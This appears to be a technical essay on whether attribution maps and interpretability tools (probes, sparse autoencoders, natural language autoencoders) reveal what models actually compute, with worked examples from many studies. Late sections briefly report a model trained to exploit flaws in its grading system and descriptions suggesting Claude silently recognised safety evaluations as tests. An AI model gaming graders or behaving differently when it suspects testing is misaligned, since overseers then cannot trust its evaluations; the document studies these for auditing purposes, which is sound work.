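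If an edge stays in both cases, we can't assume that the drawing method alone produced it, because even an untrained network passes on some information about the photograph. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found that maps from a completely randomised ResNet34 did slightly better on deletion tests than enlarged random noise.

The third row is the easiest to misread. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that its attribution maps collapsed to a nearly uniform field after randomisation of the classifier's last stages. It takes the absence of hand contours as evidence that the maps depend on learned weights and not on edges in the photograph. That is fair for its coarse, unguided maps. But a guided upsampler would also produce no edges from such a flat map, because a guide can't create a step between cells of equal value. A guided pipeline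 would therefore pass even a test based on edges, although the guide placed every outline in the trained model's map. The guide swap would reveal this, and so would shuffling the values of the trained model's coarse map among its cells, which keeps the contrast but removes the pattern.

Even the result in the last row can't locate an edge more precisely than the coarse grid does, and it doesn't show that the model used an object's shape.

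The guide swap works best when refinement happens after the model has finished running. USU scores pieces of the photograph by hiding them, so a new segmentation also changes the model's input. A border could then move because the segments changed or because the model responded differently to the new input. A learned upsampler may also behave oddly if the guide doesn't match the coarse map, since its training included no such pairs.

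The same idea extends to methods without a guide image. For gradient times input, a tester can keep the gradient and multiply it by a different photograph. For Guided Grad-CAM, the tester can combine the trained model's Grad-CAM part with the guided backpropagation part from a randomised model. The 2018 results suggest that the outlines would hardly change.

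## Can added structure be measured when the right answer is known?

In a planted-answer test, researchers build the model or the images, so they know part of the right answer in advance. If a network has no connection to the bottom of an image, for example, any colour in that part of the map is an error. Randomisation tests, by contrast, compare two maps without establishing what either should look like.

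### A network that can't see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built such a network from VGG16 in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. Its convolutional layers end in 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and the next layer has a separate weight for every cell. They fixed the weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero and trained everything else on ImageNet.

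Only the top five rows of cells can affect the prediction. Each of those cells responds to a wide area of the photograph, so together they cover the top 170 of the 224 rows of pixels. The bottom 54 rows, or 24% of the image, have no effect on the output. The network still classifies 66.5% of images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction.

They then made two sets of images, each with one image for every one of 100 kinds of animal. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another showing the same kind of animal. For STACK-GEN, an image generator drew one animal stacked on another of the same kind, and the researchers cropped the picture so that one animal was mostly in the unseen area.

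The score compares the size of the map's values in the unseen area with their size in the whole map:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert M_{\text{unseen}}\rVert}{\lVert M\rVert}$$

The bars stand for the square root of the summed squares. The right answer is 0, and an evenly coloured map would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 0.49. The table gives the averages multiplied by 100. All eight methods add up weighted feature maps, as Grad-CAM does, and differ mainly in how they set the weights.

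| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Eigen-CAM did no better than an evenly coloured map. Only about 5% of the squared values in Grad-CAM's map fall in the unseen area, so its score of 22.7 is less bad than it may look. But the unseen area contains the second animal, so a reader would probably take even faint colour there as a sign that the network had recognised it.

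The error comes from the averaging described in the opening section. A feature map that responds to fur gets a positive weight because fur in the connected cells raises the score, and Grad-CAM then applies the same weight to fur at the bottom of the image. HiResCAM gives each cell its own gradient, which is zero for every disconnected cell. Upsampling didn't cause the error, because the unseen area starts more than 80 pixels below the last row that bilinear interpolation could colour from a connected cell.

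Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ random filters, a ReLU, max-pooling and one layer of random class weights, with the weights for the bottom half set to zero. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ is at least

$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert$$

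Here $m$ is the patch of the image at that position, $\tau$ is the spread of the random weights, and the feature maps measure $h$ by $w$ cells before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ after it. The bound grows with the brightness of the patch and is the same in both halves of the image. So on average, Grad-CAM colours any part of the image that isn't black, whether or not the network can use it. The average is positive because, with random class weights, the weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, so the experiment was necessary.

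HiResCAM gets a perfect score despite an error in the other direction. Its maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% has no effect on the prediction. The pixels in between can affect the prediction through the connected cells above them, but the enlarged map places all of that influence higher up.

The table also doesn't apply to every classifier. As the opening section explained, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, so this failure can't happen there.

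### Grids with disconnected cells

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) uses grids of four photographs. In an older test, the grid pointing game, each photograph comes from a different class, and the score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the class being explained. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25. But the network takes the whole grid as input, so if the grid contains two breeds of dog, the features of one may raise the network's output for the other. A map that highlights both dogs could then be faithful.

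Their DiFull test removes this ambiguity. Each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier, so the other three photographs can't affect its score. A milder version, DiPart, separates only the final classifiers, so some information still crosses the borders between photographs. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight anything dog-like. The researchers computed 2,000 maps per method in each setting, using VGG11 and ResNet18.

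Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted both copies of the repeated class. LayerCAM, which doesn't average the gradients, avoided this error. The plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were nearly perfect, although they had done poorly at the pixel level in the ordinary grid game.

Guided backpropagation does well on this test because no signal flows back into a disconnected photograph, so the method can't copy outlines from it. In the connected photograph, it can still copy outlines that have little to do with the class, and the test would miss them. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test separates possible attributions from impossible ones but can't judge those within a connected photograph.

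Image-guided upsampling could pass in the same way. Joint bilateral upsampling could be used to refine a HiResCAM map of the network with the unseen area. In that area it would average only zeros and return zero, however many edges the guide image contained. In the visible area, every outline could still come from the photograph. These tests therefore detect colour in the wrong region, but they don't detect edges copied from the photograph into the right region.

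Building a model with a known answer can also change how a method behaves. An ordinary ResNet18 has the same protection against Grad-CAM's error as ResNet-50, because it averages over the whole image. DiFull removes this protection by averaging over each photograph separately. Results can also differ between ordinary designs. When Rao and colleagues blurred gradient-times-input maps, scores in the grid game improved on VGG11, but not on ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers.

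### "Could not use" and "did not use"

If no path connects a region of the image to the output, the model could not have used that region. This proof is rarely available for an ordinary classifier, because nearly every pixel has a path to the output. It is harder to show that the model did not use a connected region, because that requires showing that the output for this image did not depend on it.

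The answer also depends on what "use" means. *What Pixels Are Enough?* compares two kinds of map on photographs with several objects of the same class. DAVE, a sensitivity-based method, highlights all of them because each affects the output. SEAMS marks only a small subset because one object is enough to preserve the prediction. Both maps can be faithful, but someone who reads the SEAMS map as a list of everything the model responded to would wrongly conclude that the model ignored the other objects.

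Controlling which features are useful during training can help show which ones the model did use. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) trains a model to respond to a planted trigger, then replaces the pixels highlighted by the attribution map with those of the clean image. If the map found the trigger, this should undo the trigger's effect.

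### Benchmarks with planted features

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in 64-by-64-pixel images and trained three kinds of model to tell the two shapes apart. The backgrounds were random noise, smoothed noise or ordinary photographs. Only the blocks differ between the classes, so their pixels count as the right answer.

None of the 16 attribution methods was best throughout. When the blocks could move and rotate over smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which detects edges without any model, beat nearly all of them, partly because the blocks stood out clearly in this task. An edge detector can therefore score well on a planted-answer test if the planted object has obvious edges.

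The right answer in this benchmark comes from the data, not the model, and a model may use different pixels for two reasons. First, the researchers note that a model may need only some of the block's pixels, and one of their scores allows for this. Second, a model may have a good reason to use the background. If a block pixel contains the signal plus some background brightness, and a nearby background pixel has the same background brightness, subtracting the second from the first isolates the signal. A model that does this uses the background pixel, called a suppressor, even though that pixel reveals nothing about the class by itself. A faithful map should therefore include suppressors, but the benchmark counts attribution to them as an error.

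In the group's newest paper, *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. When the watermark no longer predicted the class, the first network's AUROC (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so the network had clearly relied on the watermark.

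The researchers then computed maps with five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, DeconvNet and two versions of LRP. When the watermark was present, its area got about twice the average attribution under all three conditions. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark got the most attribution in networks trained without one.

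Reversing the colour code, so that dark pixels had high numbers, showed how this happens. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. These methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so their attributions follow the pixel values. DeconvNet and the other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, as we would expect from modified backward passes that reproduce edges.

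This is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't show that the model learned a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful, because a network that has never seen a watermark may still respond to one. The AUROC of those networks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the images where watermarks appeared mostly on dogs. The researchers also dropped the signs of the attributions, tested only one network design and didn't include Grad-CAM.

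### Deletion and insertion

For an ordinary model there is no planted answer, so researchers usually rely on deletion and insertion tests like those in earlier sections. The class score should fall quickly as they remove the top-ranked pixels, and rise quickly as they restore the same pixels to a blurred or blank image. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the insertion score as an average,

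$$\text{InsAUC} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[s(x^{S})\big]$$

where $x^S$ is the image with only the pixels in $S$ restored, $s$ is the class score, and $S$ grows in the order the map gives.

An image full of blanked pixels is unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there, and the unfamiliar inputs had caused most of the original fall.

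The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with 11 different replacements, and the ranking of the methods changed substantially from one replacement to another.

They show that even linear models have this problem. Suppose two pixels have values 4 and 1 and weights 1 and 3. Replacing them with zero changes the score by 4 and 3, so the first pixel matters more, which matches the ranking from gradient times input. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second pixel matters more, which matches the ranking from a plain gradient map. Which method appears better therefore depends on how the pixels are changed, even when the model and image are the same.

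Insertion rankings were more stable, but because of a flaw in the test. It starts with nothing but fill, so about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the network's training data. Maps therefore score well if they quickly make the image resemble that data. Deletion gets most of its score from images closer to the training data.

Picard and colleagues found that the usual fills either leave information behind or make the image unfamiliar. A generative model that paints in a plausible replacement doesn't solve this. In their example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow as most important, but when the snow is removed, the generative model fills the gap with more snow. They instead compute, for each network, an image that produces no activity just before the last layer, and use it as the fill. This gave a better compromise between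 the two problems, but the fill differs between networks.

The size of the highlighted area also matters. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) proves that for binary masks, insertion favours the larger of two faithful masks, while deletion does not. In tests on segmentation models, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that insertion tended to favour broader maps, and it does not rank methods by insertion alone.

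### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to fix the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It removes the pixels ranked highest by the attribution map from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If those pixels are important, accuracy should fall more than it does when random pixels are removed.

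"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests a ranking of features by removing the top-ranked ones first and measuring accuracy, with and without retraining the model. It first used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone, which is correct because the 12 useless features were removed first. On photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

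Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), reproduced this result and explain much of it by the signs of the attributions. ROAR removes the highest values first, so pixels with large negative values remain. Many of these lie on the object, because a feature that two classes share can count against one of them. In a photograph of a kite, the remaining pixels still show the kite, and the new network learns to recognise it from them.

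They suggest keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's last layer, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They pair this with a removal test that ignores signs. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves on ImageNet. A larger area is better.

| Method | ResNet50 | Swin-T (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
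| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated gradients did well on one network and was close to random on the other. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel along the straight line from the baseline. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, the method assigns both inputs zero attribution at the point (1, 1), though changing either one alone would change the output.

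The new tests also have weaknesses. Cai and colleagues take it as a good sign that integrated gradients scores best on their smaller tests, as theory predicts. But judging the tests by that result makes them less useful as independent evidence for the method. Retraining also measures what a changed network can learn from the remaining pixels, while the map describes the original network. Training only the last layer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

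### Can an outline earn a good score by itself?

It can, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, explain how. Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ for the image after removal. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

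The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The tester wants to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information the mask's shape gives about the class. The third term cancels the second if the network can't infer the mask from the image. If the fill is a recognisable flat colour, it reveals exactly where the mask is, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all the class information in the mask's shape.

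In their example, the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, which the tester then blanks out. The retrained network can still answer correctly from the position of the blank, so accuracy doesn't fall and the map looks worthless. If the tester instead keeps the marked pixels and blanks the rest, the position of the kept pixels also reveals the answer, so the map would get a perfect score even if the tester painted those pixels white.

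The same applies to silhouettes. A refined map that follows a dog's outline gives a retrained network a dog-shaped patch, which may be enough to predict the class regardless of what the original model used. Keep-and-retrain tests, including those of Cai and colleagues, are especially vulnerable to this problem.

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by filling each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its surroundings, which makes the mask hard to see. Their test, ROAD, skips the retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it alongside the standard tests for this reason. Cai and colleagues object that many attribution methods define importance relative to a particular baseline, so a fill that differs from that baseline can bias the test.

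In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested the scores used to evaluate attribution maps. They used a map that gave almost every pixel the value 0.5 and so contained no information about the model. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map, so this map only dims the photograph. The map did about as well as real methods on Average Drop and on the combined score that Couairon and colleagues used for JAFAR. ROAD correctly gave the map a low score because it compares removing the top-ranked pixels first with removing them last.

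They then placed coloured shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds that carried no information about the class, and checked which scores agreed with the shape's known position. Average Drop agreed least, and their own score, which replaces Average Drop with ROAD in the combined score, agreed best. Many of the shapes are small, which probably helps a score that rewards small maps. The test also treats the whole shape as the right answer, which favours maps that follow outlines, as in the USU shape experiment.

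ROAD doesn't fully solve the problem for refined maps either. Its fill hides the mask, but a guided map still scores higher for covering the whole dog when the model used only the ears. A simple control is to run the same test on a plain silhouette of the dog, drawn without the model. If the refined map scores no better than the silhouette, its score is no evidence that the fine detail came from the model.

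## Do tools that read language models have the same problem?

The tools researchers use to study language models can also show structure that the model never used, even though the input is text and there is no photograph whose outlines a map could copy. The model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. People can't interpret these numbers without a tool.

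A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that predicts a property of the text from a language model's activations. To test for sentiment, a researcher might collect the activations for a thousand film reviews, label each review as positive or negative, and train the probe on the pairs. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain enough information to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. But the probe learns from the labels which patterns go with positive reviews, and the language model may never make that connection itself.

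A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns by rebuilding millions of a language model's activations, each as a sum of only a few patterns. A second language model reads the passages where a pattern was most active and writes a label for it, such as "legal terms". The patterns can reflect structure in the text rather than in the model. Words and topics recur, so an autoencoder can find patterns even in a network that has learned nothing.

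A verbaliser is a language model that receives an activation and describes it in words. It writes fluent, specific sentences whatever the activation contains, and it can fill gaps from its own knowledge.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of tests. With the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise give about 500 false positives.

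The paper reproduces the mistake with BERT, an older language model, after giving it random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes this result, but this correction doesn't help when a probe does far better than chance but no better than it would on a random network.

The paper therefore proposes a formal version of the randomisation test. The researcher runs the same analysis on $B$ copies of the network with random weights and computes

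$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where $T$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and $T_b$ is its accuracy on random copy $b$. If the probe does at least as well on 7 of 100 random copies, $\hat p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to reach the threshold, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

With 100 random copies, the test changed the findings for all three properties in the paper. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers still beat those on random copies.

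The third test used place names and a small model called Pythia-160m. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, which are the numbers the model starts from for each token. These alone predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of about 0.45, where 1 would be perfect. Random layers lowered this to 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers predicted better than the random ones, clearly so by the final layers.

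BERT's activations may still contain information about sentiment despite these results. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews. Comparing BERT with a random network isolates what training added. The paper goes slightly too far in saying that no dead salmons can remain after full randomisation, because a 5% threshold still allows 5% false alarms. A researcher who tests all twelve layers of BERT also has to correct for running twelve tests.

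### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised the weights in several ways. As a control, they gave each token a fresh set of random numbers every time it occurred.

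They trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 patterns from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each pattern, then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the pattern. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance.

Two earlier studies had found a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones using similar scores, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks among their smallest models, so size may explain part of the disagreement. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because useful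 concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, whereas most words and topics in text are.

A short calculation shows how a random network can preserve the structure of text. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the features present in the text, nearly all of them zero, and $D$ is a fixed matrix. A layer with random weights $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The list $z$ is unchanged, so an autoencoder may still be able to find it. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments these seemed to make the activations even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in full-size models.

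They did find one measure that separated the networks. For each pattern, they computed the entropy of its activity over tokens,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$. A pattern that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of 3. In random networks the entropy tended to be low at every layer, while in trained networks it rose with depth. A pattern for a single word is very easy to describe, which is probably why random networks got such good scores. The study therefore doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing in trained models, only that a high average score is poor evidence that they have found something learned.

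### Scoring a neuron's description

The way researchers score a description can also hide its faults. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active for the first three.

| Description | Active pictures that fit it | Fitting pictures that are active | Overlap (IoU) |
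|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score can't tell "pet" from "animal", and the second can't tell "pet" from "dog". Only the overlap identifies the right answer.

They turned this into two sanity checks for scores. Each check starts with a neuron and a list of the inputs that fit its correct description. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the inputs, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which makes the description too broad. A good score should fall in both tests.

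To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). A common method is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. This corresponds to the first score in the table, which failed the extra-labels test for every neuron. Correlation passed on ordinary samples, but it detected the extra labels for only 60% of neurons when half of the sample came from the most active inputs. Several well-known studies of language models have used this sampling shortcut.

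Most of the failures involve rare concepts. If a neuron responds to one input in a thousand, doubling the list adds only one wrong label per thousand inputs, which hardly affects a measure such as accuracy.

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as a minimum requirement. A neuron in a random network that responded only to "Tuesday" would get a perfect IoU for the description "the word Tuesday". The description would be correct, but it would not be evidence that the network had learned anything. These scores also measure only which inputs activate a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output.

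### Natural language autoencoders

The newest of these tools describes a whole activation in several sentences. Anthropic announced it in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious.

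The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

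A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude read passages and write down what a model might be thinking at the end of each one. Training on these guesses gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor could use, which raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial style helped keep the text readable, but no part of the training rewarded true statements.

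The descriptions contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source the passage didn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. Removing true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

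Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses and look for other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another test, the model was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then completed the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

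### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction is the wrong kind of evidence for an explanation. In their example, one part of a description links the activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the first part alone. The second part is the explanation, but replacing it with a false one would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstruction.

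An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this argument. It used two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's normal guesses about each passage, and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Starting descriptions | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
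| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed the activations almost as well with descriptions that were nearly all wrong. One likely reason is that Claude's false guesses still quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that last word reached 0.67. Reinforcement learning did remove useless additions. When every starting description ended with a sentence calling for Carthage to be destroyed, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

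The model was small. A claim counts as "plausible" here if it is true of the text, even if it doesn't describe the model's reasoning. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better. Judges found 64% of its claims about themes plausible, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. But its reconstruction was worse, with an FVE of only 0.61.

The obvious objection to Šekrst and Geld is that changing the description in the mouse experiment changed what the model did. They accept that the words pointed to a state that affects the output, but argue that this doesn't establish what role the state plays. They make the same point about evaluation awareness. On 10 of 16 safety and capability evaluations, the descriptions suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that Claude thought it was being tested, and in seven of those evaluations Claude never said so. More realistic prompts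 tended to make the descriptions mention testing less often, but this would also happen if the state only registered artificial-looking prompts.

Their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to the explanatory part is too strong, since they concede earlier that explanatory words can move the reconstruction. But their main argument holds, because the score depends on where the words move the reconstruction, not on whether they are true. They propose reporting the two kinds of claim separately and testing the explanatory ones by changing the model's activations.

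### Could the text alone give the same answers?

A description can also be correct even if the tool recovers nothing from the activation except the text that produced it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with two older verbalisers. Patchscopes inserts the activation of one token into a second copy of the model, which gets no further training. LIT trains the second copy to answer questions about all the activations from one layer. The questions came from a standard test of facts such as a country's currency. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but no activations.

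| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

On average, the text alone worked as well as or better than the activations, so a high score on this test is not evidence that a verbaliser has revealed anything about the model's inner workings.

The researchers then trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented countries and foods. Neither verbaliser answered any question about these people correctly. This may be partly because the facts were hard to extract from the activations. In a related experiment, a linear probe got only 18% to 38% of such answers right from the activations.

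The reverse experiment is more convincing. Only the verbaliser had learned about the invented people, not the model under study. LIT answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the topic, and Patchscopes answered 24% to 50%. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, but none could have come from the model under study.

Li and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their evaluations too. The same doubt affects their most impressive result. They gave an automated auditor a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. The model's training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of these flaws. With the autoencoder's help, the auditor found the cause of the behaviour without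 seeing the training data. It had not done this reliably with other tools.

However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights contained the fictitious study, and it may have drawn the study from those weights instead of the activation. This hardly matters for the audit, because the altered model had learned the same thing, but it is a serious problem for a claim about what the model was computing at a particular word. Some evidence suggests that the activation also contributed, since the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer included individual flaws but not the grading system.

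### How far the likeness to upsampling goes

Verbalisers are the closest match to guided upsampling. In the Korean example, the activation probably supplied the general topic and the verbaliser's knowledge of Korean history supplied the title, much as a coarse map supplies a region and the photograph supplies the outline of an ear. Verbalisers' claims also become less accurate as they get more detailed. The autoencoder trained on false descriptions resembles a refined map that reproduces every cell's average but puts the edges in the wrong places.

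Probes and sparse autoencoders fit the comparison less well. The patterns they find in a random network do exist in its activations, because they come from the text and the random layers preserve them. This is more like guided backpropagation, which reconstructs a photograph even when the network's filters are random.

A verbaliser's assumptions are also harder to isolate than a guide image. A tester can replace the image and see which edges move, but the verbaliser's knowledge is spread throughout its weights. But a verbaliser that began as a copy of the model shares much of the model's knowledge, so its guesses about the model may be right more often than the edges of a guide image.

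The missing information is also different. Averaging removes fine detail from a coarse map, whereas Li and colleagues could reconstruct the input text with high fidelity from a single layer's activations. But an activation doesn't determine what the model will do with it, because that depends on the later layers. The same activation could have different roles in two networks. Changing the activation and running the model again can show its role, but a more complete description of the activation wouldn't.

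*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A and one that mentions only B both predict every output correctly, so ordinary inputs can't distinguish them. Switching off A leaves the output unchanged, which rules out the explanation that mentions only A, and switching off B rules out the other.

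## What should an auditor accept as evidence from a map?

Suppose an auditor is checking a classifier that detects lesions on chest X-rays. Radiographers place a metal letter beside the patient to mark the left or right side, and hospitals use different styles of letter. A model can learn that one style comes from a hospital with many seriously ill patients, so the auditor needs to know whether this classifier relies on the marker.

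### A lesion and a marker in one cell

The classifier's Grad-CAM map has 7 by 7 cells. If the X-ray covers 42 cm in each direction, each cell covers a square 6 cm wide. One cell near the shoulder contains both a small lesion and the marker. Its value is 1.0, and the cells around it have values of 0.1. The map has only one value for the two objects, so it can't show which of them raised the score.

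The software then refines the map by joint bilateral upsampling, with the X-ray as the guide image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the centre of the hot cell falls on the lesion (0.6), the centre of the next cell falls on the shoulder bone (0.8), and the marker is pure white (1.0). With $\sigma_r = 0.1$, the colour weights of these two cells at a marker pixel are

$$e^{-0.4^2/0.02} = e^{-8} \quad\text{(hot cell)}, \qquad e^{-0.2^2/0.02} = e^{-2} \quad\text{(shoulder cell)}$$

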